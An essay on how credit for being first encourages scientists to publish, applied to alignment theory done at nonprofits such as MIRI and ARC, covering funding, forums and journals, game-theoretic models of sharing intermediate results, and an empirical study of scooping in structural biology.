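# Credit for being first in open science, and alignment theory done outside academia

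## Alignment theory outside universities, and knowledge as a public good

Alignment theory is conceptual and mathematical work on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, as opposed to experiments on particular models. Much of the early work came from nonprofits and online forums, where few researchers depended on journals, permanent university posts or citation counts. In most sciences, researchers receive credit through these channels, meaning that other researchers recognize a result as theirs. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued that credit gives scientists a reason to make their findings public. If so, a field that gives little credit should have trouble getting its results published, checked and used. Alignment theory is an imperfect test of this prediction, because its researchers have sometimes withheld results for reasons unrelated to credit.

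In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wrote that he had stumbled on an answer to the original version of the tiling agents problem, the problem of how a reasoning system can justifiably trust a successor that reasons the way it does (Soares, 2018). He had not written up the solution, but in a footnote he promised a paper soon, "Or, at least, eventually", and added that he was not putting much time into papers. In its appeal to donors that year, MIRI called the paper forthcoming and said that several results outsiders could already read were relatively small beside it.

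Someone in that position can post the proof on a forum, spend months turning it into a paper that a stranger could check, or keep it in a private document. MIRI had just made the private document its default, so most results would stay inside the institute unless somebody explicitly decided to release them. Soares argued that exposition takes time away from research, that outsiders gain little from half-formed ideas, and that an insight about alignment might also help somebody build a more capable and more dangerous system. He added that researchers had reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they knew nothing would leave the room. He also expected substantial drawbacks, since MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less outside criticism, help other researchers less, and give donors less to judge it by.

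Neither list includes personal recognition. Soares saw that someone else might independently find a withheld result, which academic scientists dread as being "scooped", but he counted this as wasted effort rather than a loss to the original discoverer.

### What the work looks like

Two examples illustrate the range. MIRI researchers proved that programs able to read each other's source code can reliably cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betrayal is each player's best move whatever the other does. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), another Berkeley nonprofit, has conjectured that someone who understands how a neural network's parts produce its outputs can estimate its average behaviour at least as well as by running it on random inputs with the same computing effort.

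ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle, and an example shows its appeal. *Competing with sampling*, a summary of an ARC post, describes a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so an observer who only ran the system would need about 10¹⁸ trials to expect to see the catastrophe once. An observer who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each one from roughly three million trials and multiply the results.

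The Alignment Journal, which began inviting papers in 2026, has a workable test for alignment theory: a claim should still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Its editors include theorems, impossibility results, formal frameworks and conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong". They also accept experiments that probe such claims, so theory is not sharply separated from empirical work.

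### Who does it and who pays

MIRI is the oldest of the organisations, and its accounts of its own history differ a little. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described technical research as its main focus from 2000 to about 2022. MIRI gave a more exact chronology in an earlier strategy post, according to which it built communities concerned with existential risk from roughly 2006 to 2012, turned to mathematical research on agents in 2013, and pursued a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017 to 2020. It then reoriented and eventually put policy and communications first. The theory MIRI is known for therefore dates mostly from the 2010s, and its first research agenda from 2014. Much of the discussion of this theory took place on LessWrong, a public forum that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009.

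Private donors paid for this work. MIRI's 2018 fundraiser collected $946,981 from 345 donors, or about $2,700 each (MIRI 2018). Gifts on that scale could not have sustained the institute, whose yearly expenses between 2019 and 2024 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, according to its later figures. Larger donors and foundations mattered more, and they still do. The 2025 appeal relied on a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports much of this field. By then the money mostly funded other work, as MIRI now has communications and governance teams and does only a small amount of technical alignment research.

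ARC took over part of this work. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 after working on alignment at the company OpenAI, and the EA Forum's reference entry records that it had received over $260,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Its first well-known problem was "eliciting latent knowledge". *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, explains the problem using a model that predicts security-camera footage. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict a reassuring picture while representing internally that something is wrong. The problem is to extract that internal knowledge. The visitor found the idea philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments. ARC has since reorganised its agenda around the matching sampling principle.

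Timaeus, a younger nonprofit, applies singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry to study how models such as neural networks learn. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in mathematics at the University of Melbourne for this work. In 2026 he and colleagues joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, to start a nonprofit called Resolution, which aims for 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its founders wrote that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory. They were recruiting at the time, which gave them a reason to make this claim, but the sizes of MIRI's and ARC's budgets make it believable.

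Resolution's funding is on a new scale. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, with another $52 million that depends on hiring and the need for computing power. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in all of 2024. This single grant is about thirteen times that sum, though the comparison is rough because the grant is spread over an unstated period.

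Government funding arrived in July 2025, when AISI launched the Alignment Project with over £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and philanthropies. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* named the first 60 recipients. Applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries had submitted more than 800 proposals, so about one in thirteen succeeded. Public support for the field is not yet steady. AISI planned another round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though further academic grants would follow.

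Companies employ the largest share of alignment researchers, though few of these researchers do theory. Resolution's founders, some of whom have worked on alignment teams at companies, believe most safety research at the leading developers has narrowed to a few approaches, most of them purely empirical.

### How far "outside academia" still holds

The phrase "outside academia" described where alignment theorists worked fairly well around 2014, but it no longer does. The Alignment Project's recipients include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and information shape the behaviour of AI systems, and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who want to make the outcome of training more predictable. The Alignment Journal's senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, as well as Murfet and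 Vanessa Kosoy, who come from nonprofits. Some people work both inside and outside universities. Jacob Tsimerman, an adviser to the journal who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a professor of mathematics at Toronto and also does safety research at OpenAI.

Publication has changed less. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an announcement by the organisers of a conference on mathematical alignment research, acknowledges that far more alignment work now appears at machine learning conferences than before, but says that most of it concerns near-term problems that can be tackled experimentally. The organisers thought that academic journals were still a poor fit for abstract and long-term work, much of which appeared on forums or circulated privately. They had their own venue to promote, but Soares had made a similar complaint as an author seven years earlier. He knew of no place in AI to publish a paper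 whose whole contribution was that its authors had stopped being confused about something.

For the economic argument about credit, a work's venue and audience matter more than its author's employer. A professor who posts a theorem about agents on a forum has a salary, colleagues and a pension, but may still get no credit for the post when being considered for promotion. Judged by venue and audience, the abstract end of alignment theory remained largely outside academia in the mid-2020s.

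### Forums, preprints and journals

LessWrong is open to the public, although moderators screen new accounts. Readers vote posts and comments up or down. The votes add up to a score called karma, and votes from users with more karma count for more. The same team runs the Alignment Forum, where only approved members can post directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The screening can delay even people with excellent credentials. The founders of Resolution listed themselves alphabetically on their launch post, except that they put Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, first because a less established account would have faced a lengthy check.

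Karma measures approval by whoever reads a post. Scores vary on LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center* page, which collects posts about ARC. A 2023 report on tests for dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 and Claude has 233 points and 54 comments. Eric Neyman's 2025 post on competing with sampling, which set out ARC's central conjecture, has 126 points and 11 comments. A 27-minute technical post by Oliver Daniels on estimation methods for neural networks has 33 points and no comments. Daniels's post may be weaker, or fewer people may be able to judge it, and the score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

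A preprint server is a public repository where researchers post papers before, or instead of, sending them to a journal. The best known is arXiv, which began in physics in 1991. Moderators check that a submission is on topic and looks like research, but nobody referees it. The server dates each version and keeps it available, which makes a preprint easier to cite than a web page that its author can change without notice.

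Academic journals add peer review. An editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who report on whether it is correct and worth publishing, and the authors usually have to revise it. The journal then publishes the version of record, the fixed and permanently archived version that others cite. A citation is a later paper's formal reference to an earlier one, and hiring committees and funders often count citations as a crude measure of influence. Tenure is a permanent university appointment, which scholars typically earn after several years of probation, largely for their publications.

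According to the *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a forum spreads a result almost at once and draws comments within hours or days from the most interested readers. A journal takes months, but it ensures that at least one competent person closely reads a manuscript that others might skim or ignore, and it pushes authors to compare their work with earlier work. ARC relies mainly on its own blog, where even an attentive reader can fall behind. In a 2026 overview of its research, ARC acknowledged that its two most recent public accounts lacked much of what it now considers central, because both came before about 15 months of rapid development.

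### Why markets underpay for a theorem

Someone has to pay for research before it can be posted anywhere, and economists have a standard account of why ordinary buyers will not. David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science” and the Balance between Private Property*, begins this account with Thomas Jefferson's remark that someone could light a taper from his without leaving him in the dark. Knowledge is non-rival: one person's use of a theorem leaves no less of it for others. Learning enough mathematics to follow the proof may be expensive, but a reader who has done so can keep using the theorem at no further cost to anyone.

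It is also hard to exclude people from using knowledge. An owner can keep an idea secret, but using it tends to reveal something about it, and even knowing that something can be done helps others do it. When Soares mentioned that he had a solution to the original tiling agents problem, he gave others the useful information that one existed. David adds that people trust a finding less when its methods are kept secret. Economists call something a public good when it is non-rival and it is hard to exclude people from using it.

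Markets can fail to fund a theorem even when its total benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose that a theorem costs *c* to produce and that its *n* users would gain *v₁*, *v₂*, …, *vₙ* from it. The theorem is worth producing whenever *v₁* + *v₂* + … + *vₙ* is greater than *c*, but a buyer acting alone will pay for it only if their own gain exceeds *c*. If the theorem takes $200,000 of researchers' time and fifty groups would each gain $10,000, the total benefit is $500,000, but each group would gain only a twentieth of the cost and has reason to wait for another to pay. Selling the finished theorem does not solve this problem, because buyers want to know what they are getting before they pay, and once they have seen the proof they no longer need to buy it.

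The argument allows for companies funding some alignment research, because a company will pay for the part of the benefit that it can keep. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgments of its answers, came out of work at OpenAI, and developers had a good commercial reason to want it because it made their products usable. A proof that some future class of systems is safe, or cannot be safe, benefits nearly everyone but gives its discoverer little to sell, so theoretical work should be the most underfunded.

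Economists list three remedies. Under patronage, a government or foundation pays researchers in advance, lets them choose much of what they study, and expects them to publish the results. Under property, the state grants patents and copyrights so that creators can charge for use. This restores the incentive to invent but excludes users who could have benefited at no extra cost. Under public procurement, an agency decides what it wants to know, contracts for the research, and controls what happens to the findings, as defence ministries do.

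Alignment theory is funded almost entirely by patronage. Property offers it little, since patent law generally does not cover mathematical results as such, and companies rely on secrecy instead. The Alignment Project somewhat resembles procurement, because the funder says what kind of result it wants. UK AISI's *How to apply* asks for projects that develop mitigations for safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems. Shortlisted applicants also worked with AISI's team on their plans and budgets before the final assessment, according to UK AISI's announcement of the grants. MIRI's 2018 policy fits none of the three remedies well. In David's account, private organisations keep knowledge secret to profit from it. MIRI, however, was funded by gifts and kept its results secret because it feared what others might do with them and thought that explaining them was a poor use of time.

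A funder can see whether researchers turn up and attend meetings, but not whether their ideas are any good, so it has to judge them by results. Universities do this through refereed papers and citations, together with the rule that credit goes to whoever makes a result public first. Donors and employers outside universities have had to find substitutes. Soares conceded that nondisclosure would make it harder for prospective donors to tell whether MIRI deserved support. ARC advertises salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 for most researchers and hires mainly through trial visits of one to three months. It expects to offer a full-time job without a trial visit only to people with a "legible research track-record".

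## How rewarding the first discoverer encourages disclosure

Universities can judge researchers by their published results partly because researchers are so keen to publish. Dasgupta and David traced this keenness to the priority rule, under which whoever publishes first gets the credit and later arrivals get little or nothing. In *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, Dasgupta and David (1985) argued that science differs from technology in how urgently scientists disclose what they learn, rather than in the usual criteria, such as how abstract the work is or who pays for it. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) restate the argument in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge* and count military laboratories as technology, despite their public funding, because they keep their findings secret. The 1985 paper became a book chapter in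 1987, and Dasgupta and David (1994) built a wider account of scientific institutions on it in *Toward a new economics of science*.

In 1942 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that scientists treat their findings as common property and that a discoverer may claim only recognition and esteem. Heesen (2017) recounts in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that Merton called this norm "communism". In 1957 Merton wrote about how fiercely scientists argue over who was first. He quoted the French scientist François Arago, who said that "about the same time" proves nothing, since a claim to priority might depend on hours or even minutes. Merton thought that science as an institution would suffer if it kept giving credit to the wrong people, but Barba Navaretti and colleagues complain that he left it unclear how. Dasgupta and David, who wanted to explain the behaviour Merton had described,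 found a mechanism in the economics of contracts.

### Why only the first result pays

The argument starts from the funder's need to judge researchers by results, even though a good result may owe a lot to luck and a year without results may follow an honest attempt at a very hard problem. If funders paid for effort or good intentions instead, every researcher would claim to have them and nobody could refute the claim. Barba Navaretti and colleagues observe that a scientist who fails at a difficult problem may get sympathy but not admiration, which they think is unavoidable because outsiders can only examine a success.

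The funder must then decide what each result is worth. David contrasts research with coal mining. A second ton of coal is worth about as much as the first, so the miners who dig them should earn about the same. A second paper reporting exactly the same result as the first adds much less, though David allows that repetition helps show whether a finding is reliable.

Rewarding runners-up is also difficult in practice, because once the winner has announced a discovery, anyone can copy it and claim to have reached it independently. A scientific community therefore usually cannot rank the losers as a tennis tournament does. Barba Navaretti and colleagues admit exceptions, because researchers with strong records become known to their peers. For example, the biologist Peter Medawar was almost certain that Linus Pauling would soon have found the structure of DNA if James Watson and Francis Crick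 had not. Repetition may be worth more for a theorem than the coal comparison suggests, since a second proof by another route can teach readers something new. But proofs are also easier to copy, because a rival who has read one can rewrite it without running any experiments.

A researcher who wants credit for being first has to show other people what the result is and when it existed, so rewarding the first discoverer encourages disclosure. Scientists acquire a kind of property in a finding by giving up exclusive possession of it, which Medawar called "moral possession". Unlike a patent, credit lets everyone use the finding while the discoverer keeps the reputation.

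A researcher can claim priority without disclosing much. In 1610 Galileo used an anagram to announce that he had seen Saturn as a "triple star", the first sighting of its rings. Merton explained that this established the date of the idea without alerting rivals to it before Galileo had developed it further. Soares's remark in 2018 that he had solved the original tiling agents problem achieved less, because it did not commit him to a particular solution that readers could later compare with a rival's. Rewarding priority leads to disclosure only where other researchers refuse to recognise claims whose content is kept secret.

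Publication also lets people who understand the subject check the result. Barba Navaretti and colleagues point out that later users benefit even if they don't check it themselves, because a more reliable finding allows them to take bigger risks elsewhere in their work. Some readers can do more with the result because they have skills or equipment that the discoverer lacks. David adds that peers decide how significant a contribution is, and they tend to value what advances their own research. A researcher who wants credit therefore has a reason to choose problems whose solutions other people need.

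The priority rule is what economists call incentive-compatible, meaning that people who pursue their own interests end up doing what the group needs. Society benefits from a discovery no matter who makes it, but individual scientists care a great deal about being first. The rule turns this otherwise useless rivalry into a reason to work hard and publish quickly.

The argument depends on each of its steps. If funders could observe effort directly, they could pay wages for it instead. If peers gave credit for sealed claims, a researcher could get credit for being first without disclosing anything useful. If no competent reader read the paper, publishing it would bring no reward.

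### The salary beside the prize

A reward that goes only to winners makes research a risky way to earn a living. Suppose ten equally able researchers compete for a $1 million prize. Each can expect $100,000 on average, but nine of them will get nothing. People without private wealth would be reluctant to enter, and the problem would be worst for the hardest questions, where several years might pass before anyone won.

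Borrowing would not help much. A lender couldn't observe the researcher's effort any better than a funder could, and a borrower who already had the money might slack off, lose the race and default. Paying everyone a flat fee for entering would not work well either, because researchers would collect it whether or not they found anything. Barba Navaretti and colleagues conclude that scientists need both a wage that doesn't depend on their results and a bonus for being first. The bonus may be a promotion, a grant, a prize or the esteem of colleagues.

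The best size for the fixed part depends on who can best bear the risk. A funder with many projects can absorb one failure more easily than a researcher with one career. In standard contract theory, the best arrangement is close to a flat fee when the work is very risky or the worker is very averse to risk. When neither is true, the worker should keep nearly all the value of what they produce. Barba Navaretti and colleagues place science near the flat fee and commercial technology near the other extreme.

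Universities pay the flat fee as a wage for teaching. They can see whether a professor gives lectures and supervises students, and they leave research, which is uncertain, to be rewarded by credit. The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose 1962 analysis of invention was the starting point for Dasgupta and David, called the fit between teaching and research "something of a lucky accident". Alignment nonprofits pay salaries with no teaching attached, and ARC's are high. These salaries protect researchers against bad luck, but a salary alone gives them no particular reason to publish and does not help the employer tell good research from bad.

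Credit also encourages disclosure only among people who want it. Nobody can sell a finding after publishing it, so much of the reward has to be something other than money. Barba Navaretti and colleagues think that research training instils the necessary tastes, including a craving for recognition from peers and some disdain for wealth as a motive. Someone who learned mathematics at a university may keep those tastes after leaving, but someone who entered a field mainly to avert a catastrophe may care less about getting credit for a theorem.

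### Princes who could not judge mathematics

The priority rule also depends on an audience that keeps track of who did what. *From Keeping 'Nature's Secrets' to the Institutionalization of 'Open Science'* (David, 2001) describes how such an audience formed, beginning with why this was unlikely. Medieval alchemists hid their methods. Craftsmen guarded their recipes, often because their guilds required it, and merchants kept new trade routes to themselves. Many scholars also believed that knowledge of nature's secrets would give the common people dangerous power, a worry similar to Soares's about results that might help somebody build a dangerous AI system.

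David traces openness in science to the courts of Renaissance Europe, where rulers supported scholars partly for practical work, such as designing fortifications or draining land. A ruler might want to keep the results of that work secret. But rulers also supported scholars for prestige, because a court full of famous people made its prince look magnificent. An astronomer hired for this purpose was useful only if his discoveries became widely known. Galileo, for example, named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family and urged his patron, the Grand Duke of Tuscany, to give telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons.

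Patrons could judge a painter by looking at his paintings, but during the sixteenth century students of nature began to use mathematics that few patrons could follow. A patron who chose badly risked the embarrassment of sponsoring a fraud or, much worse, a heretic. According to David, rulers therefore came to rely on what other mathematicians thought. Experts had to show that their peers respected them, so they circulated results in letters, set each other public puzzles and competed in open contests. Later they elected one another to learned societies. MIRI's donors had a similar problem judging the research they funded, and MIRI's 2018 policy made it worse.

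David thinks the rivalry between courts mattered as much as the patrons' ignorance. A new discovery could not bring equal glory to two princes, so they competed for the same scholars. Most patrons paid too little or too unreliably for a scholar to depend on just one, so scholars had good reason to make themselves known as widely as possible. The competition for their services won them more money and independence than a single ruler would have offered. David contrasts this with imperial China, which had the talent but was a unified state, and did not develop open science.

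The timing supports part of this account. Networks of correspondence and public contests were well established before the Royal Society of London was founded in 1660 and the French Académie Royale des Sciences in 1666, so the academies cannot have created them. It is harder to show that the patrons' inability to judge mathematics was the cause, because the comparison with China is a single case and China differed from Europe in many other ways.

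Heesen dates the norm of open communication to around 1665, when the first two scientific journals appeared and many scientists still valued secrecy. Galileo had used anagrams to protect his priority half a century earlier. The wish to be first therefore seems older than the norm of sharing discoveries openly, and journals helped connect the two by giving researchers a regular place to publish dated claims in full.

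### How a race spreads researchers out

Priority affects which problems people work on as well as whether they publish. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a scientific community often does better when some of its members pursue a less promising approach, in case the leading one fails. He found that the desire for credit could help self-interested researchers divide their efforts in this way.

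Suppose nine equally able researchers can choose between an approach with a 60% chance of working and an alternative with a 30% chance. If an approach works, everyone on it is equally likely to finish first and take the credit. If all nine choose the better approach, each has about a 7% chance of credit (60% ÷ 9), but anyone who moved to the alternative would be alone on it and have a 30% chance. Researchers gain by moving until six are on the better approach and three are on the alternative. Each then has a 10% chance, and nobody can improve on it by switching. If they all just wanted to work on the approach most likely to succeed, nobody would try the alternative.

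Michael Strevens, another philosopher, argued in 2003 that the purpose of the priority rule is to divide labour among researchers. The rule does this well where a second success adds little to the first, which he took to be characteristic of science. His explanation of how researchers distribute themselves across projects uses a premise that Dasgupta and David had used to explain why researchers publish.

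Crowding can also keep people out of a race. In *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems*, Bergstrom, Foster and Song (2016) imagine three scholars who might try to decode some prehistoric symbols. Solving the problem is worth 20 units of credit. The race will displace 5 units' worth of the entrants' other work, whoever they are, which leaves 15 to compete for. Each entrant also loses 4 units getting started. Alice has resources and ability worth 10, Bob 5 and Carol 4, and their chances of winning are in the same proportions. If Alice and Bob enter, Alice can expect 10 − 4 = 6 and Bob 5 − 4 = 1. If Carol joined them, she would have 4 of the 19 units of resources and ability and could expect only about 3.2 units of credit, less than the 4 she would lose getting started, so she does better to carry on with her usual research.

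None of this guarantees that researchers will spread out in the best way. Barba Navaretti and colleagues cite work by Dasgupta and the economist Eric Maskin showing that competing teams tend to choose projects that are more alike than is best for society. Priority can draw some researchers away from the most crowded problem and still leave too many working on it.

### The case for keeping quiet

The argument for disclosure is most convincing for a finished result. Many findings are intermediate results, which are useful in themselves but also help rivals reach something larger. Their discoverer can claim a little credit now or stay silent and try for all of it later. Dasgupta and David wrote in 1994 of a tension between full disclosure and the urge to win. Strevens put it more strongly in a 2017 paper that Heesen discusses. He argued that the interests of scientists and society seem directly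 opposed before a discovery but coincide afterwards, because the winner wants to publish. Every scientist would gain if all of them shared their progress, but each would do better to keep quiet, so Strevens thought they needed an agreement that the community would enforce.

*Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) recounts the invention of the laser. In the summer of 1958, Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes had worked out how a laser could operate but had not built one. They published the idea and applied for a patent. This was wise in one respect, because Gordon Gould filed a similar application the following March and was refused. But their paper also started a race among American laboratories and gave competitors crucial help. Theodore Maiman won the race in May 1960. Publishing early had secured Schawlow and Townes credit for the theory, but it probably lost them credit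 for building the first laser.

Boyer modeled this choice with two researchers who must each complete a series of steps in order. The model's assumptions disfavor sharing, since anyone who publishes a step loses their entire lead. But when every step is equally hard and earns equal credit, a researcher still does better to publish each one immediately than to save them all for the end, because publishing a step guarantees credit for it, while withholding it only improves the researcher's chance at the next one.

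Heesen extended the result to any number of researchers, who may work at different speeds on steps of different difficulty. He assumed that credit for each step, relative to later steps, is at least proportional to its difficulty. The only equilibrium, where nobody would gain by changing strategy alone, is then for everyone to share. In one of his examples, two steps earn 16 units of credit each and one researcher works three times as fast as the other. If both share, the fast one expects 24 units and the slow one 8. Hiding results while the other shares would lower the fast one's expected credit to 23.25 and the slow one's to 5.75.

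### A worked example

In an example in the spirit of these models, A and B are equally fast researchers who need two steps to solve a problem. Step one earns credit *k* and step two earns 1, so *k* = 0.5 means that step one is worth half as much. Waiting times are memoryless, so a researcher who has already spent a year on a step is no closer to finishing it than one who started this morning. A and B are therefore equally likely to be the next to finish a step, whichever steps they are on. A has just completed step one and B has not.

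If A shares, A collects *k* at once. B no longer needs to work on step one, and the two start level on step two, which A wins half the time:

- A's expected credit from sharing = *k* + 0.5 × 1 = *k* + 0.5.

If A hides the result, A starts step two while B is still on step one. Half the time A completes step two before B completes step one, publishes both steps and takes *k* + 1. The other half of the time B completes step one first, and A's prospects then depend on what B does.

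Suppose that B would share. B takes the credit for step one, and A has an even chance of winning step two, worth 0.5:

- A's expected credit from hiding = 0.5(*k* + 1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5*k* + 0.75.
- Sharing is better when *k* + 0.5 > 0.5*k* + 0.75, so 0.5*k* > 0.25, or *k* > 0.5.

Now suppose that B would hide. Both have completed step one in secret, and whoever finishes step two will take everything. A's share of that race is worth 0.5(*k* + 1):

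- A's expected credit from hiding = 0.5(*k* + 1) + 0.5 × 0.5(*k* + 1) = 0.75(*k* + 1).
- Sharing is better when *k* + 0.5 > 0.75*k* + 0.75, so 0.25*k* > 0.25, or *k* > 1.

Three values of *k* show the pattern:

| Credit for step one (*k*) | A shares | A hides, and B would share | A hides, and B would hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 1.2 | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.65 |

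When step one earns 0.4, A should hide regardless of what B would do, and when it earns 1.2, A should share. At 0.8, A should share if B would share and hide if B would hide. So between 0.5 and 1, either sharing or hiding can sustain itself, and the field's norms determine which one does.

This middle range exists only if researchers who finish step one assume they are ahead. In a field where people hide their results, the lack of a published result is weak evidence of a lead. A researcher finishes step one before the rival half the time. A quarter of the time, the researcher finishes it after the rival has secretly done so but before the rival has finished step two. So among researchers who have just finished step one and seen nothing published, one in three is behind without knowing it.

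Someone who is behind should always share, since sharing brings *k* + 0.5 and hiding only 0.5*k* + 0.5, a difference of 0.5*k*. For someone who is ahead of a hider, the gain from sharing is 0.25*k* − 0.25, which is negative when *k* is below 1. A researcher who allows for both possibilities weighs them two to one:

- Expected gain from sharing = ⅔(0.25*k* − 0.25) + ⅓(0.5*k*) = ⅓*k* − ⅙, which is positive when *k* > 0.5.

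A careful researcher's threshold is therefore 0.5, whatever the custom of the field. Norms make a difference only among people who overestimate their lead, which may be common. Dasgupta and David gave norms a larger role. According to a summary of their work, they thought that scientists deal with each other so often that strong norms can overcome many of the inefficiencies of a race.

The lower threshold agrees with Boyer, who found that when research is hard, a researcher should hide step one only if step two earns more than about twice as much. For equally difficult steps, Heesen's condition requires *k* to be at least 1, which is sufficient for sharing but not necessary. He also reports a looser condition from Siddhartha Banerjee and colleagues, under which everyone sharing is an equilibrium. The threshold for *k* is then again 0.5 with two equal rivals, but only 0.1 with ten. A head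 start is worth less when nine other people might catch up, so even a little immediate credit is better than waiting.

Hiding also delays the solution. If each step takes one researcher a year on average, A and B will complete a step in six months on average when both work on it. They can expect to finish the problem in twelve months if A shares and fifteen if A hides, because in half of cases B spends six months repeating what A has already done.

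Researchers can learn to share by trial and error, without working through this reasoning. Heesen considers people who usually stick to their habits, occasionally try the alternative, and keep whichever brought more credit. If credit is proportional to difficulty, they end up sharing nearly all the time.

### Steps that earn too little

The models predict that researchers will hide results when the rewards are wrong. In another of Heesen's examples, both steps earn 16, but researchers complete step two three times as fast as step one. Each expects 16 if both share and also if both hide. A researcher who hides while the rival shares expects 17 and leaves the rival with 15, so both hide, though neither gains by it. Boyer finds the same incentive to hide but thinks it does limited harm, because researchers will soon complete an easy final step and disclose the whole result.

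Heesen is more concerned about early steps that earn little credit and lead to a large prize. He notes that scientists tend to reward a contribution's importance, which may not match its difficulty, and that whoever completes the final step can get an outsized share of the credit. Mathematicians do sometimes honour the earlier work. Richard Hamilton created the programme that helped to solve the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, though Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Lipton (2010), in *Who Gets The Credit*, lists several major prizes that Hamilton has won, including one for a seminal contribution to research. But Hamilton's contribution was exceptional, so his prizes are weak evidence of how much credit an ordinary lemma earns.

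In the worked example, the kind of paper for which Soares knew of no AI venue would be a first step with *k* close to zero. Boyer concludes that publishing a step worth nothing only helps the competition, so a researcher who cared only about credit would wait. Soares had other reasons for waiting, but waiting would have lost him little credit.

Some useful material is too small to count as a step. Strevens objected that journals do not print most raw data or details of method, so the promise of credit for papers will not lead scientists to share them. Heesen replies that scientists do in fact share much less of this material, and that a community which wants it should start giving credit for it. Boyer imagines a new journal that accepts half-steps, each worth half the credit. Researchers would then have reason to publish those too, and journals could accept ever smaller steps until the effort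 of writing, reviewing and finding so many tiny papers outweighed their value. A forum post takes little effort to publish, so it could make much smaller steps worth sharing, provided that readers give credit for them.

Boyer and Heesen also assume that everyone stays in the race until the end. Bergstrom and colleagues let researchers decide whether to take part, and find that sharing can then delay a solution. When partial results earn credit, someone who would otherwise have worked on the problem to the end may take the credit for the easy steps and leave. In Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, a firm that is ahead may even reveal a promising result to persuade its rival to give up, but keep a very good one secret.

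Heesen suggests a way to tell whether scientists share for credit or because of an agreement like the one Strevens described. Under such an agreement, a scientist who withholds a result is cheating direct competitors, so they should complain the loudest. In Heesen's model, withholding is a mistake that benefits those competitors. The people with a grievance are those working on neighbouring problems, who must wait longer for a result they could have used.

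## What studies of other sciences show about priority

In the models of Boyer and Heesen, whoever publishes a step first gets all the credit for it. If runners-up keep a large share of the credit in practice, researchers have less to gain from racing. Economists long had little evidence on the size of that share, because researchers who lose a race often abandon the project and leave no record of it.

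### How much the loser of a race forfeits

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, identified teams that lost races to publish in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Before publishing a structure, biologists must upload it to the Protein Data Bank, a public repository. The upload stays confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, and becomes public after a year if there is no paper. Hill and Stein looked for cases where a second team uploaded the same protein, or a very similar one, before the first team's version became public, so the second team must have finished without seeing the first team's structure. The study found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

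In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data on a pair of interacting proteins seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before the Leiden team, and its version became public two months earlier. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. The Leiden paper, which reported an essentially identical arrangement, appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

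On average, losing papers received 21% fewer citations than winning ones over five years, or about 44% of the two papers' combined total. Losing papers were also about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but only 3% less likely to be published at all. Winning teams came from highly ranked universities slightly more often, which could exaggerate the penalty for losing, but adjusting for the teams' records changed the estimates little.

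Editors impose most of this penalty. When both papers in a race reached ranked journals, the loser received 16% fewer citations, but the gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journal. Some scooped papers did get into journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, but 90% of those were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Readers cite similar papers in similar journals almost equally. A forum has no editor to reject the second proof of a theorem, so if its readers behaved like structural biologists, the second author would lose little.

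The delay between the two results matters too. Losers whose structures came out within a month of the winner's got as many citations as the winner, while those about eight months behind got half as many. Some of the slower teams may have had weaker projects, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Still, Arago's view that "about the same time" proves nothing poorly describes how structural biologists share credit. The repository may help the runners-up, because a confidential, dated upload can prove that a team did its own work. That addresses the reason Dasgupta and David gave for losers going unrewarded, which was that nobody can tell an independent discovery from a copy.

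Reputation can matter more than being first. Hill and Stein predicted from each team's record how often other scientists would cite it, and called teams above the median high-reputation. High-reputation teams that beat low-reputation ones received 65% of the pair's combined citations, while low-reputation teams that beat high-reputation ones received only 46%, even though the two groups' structures were about equally good. Hill and Stein suggest that busy readers use a familiar name as a guide to quality. Few people can judge difficult alignment theory, so its readers may rely on names even more, and an unknown author could gain little from being first.

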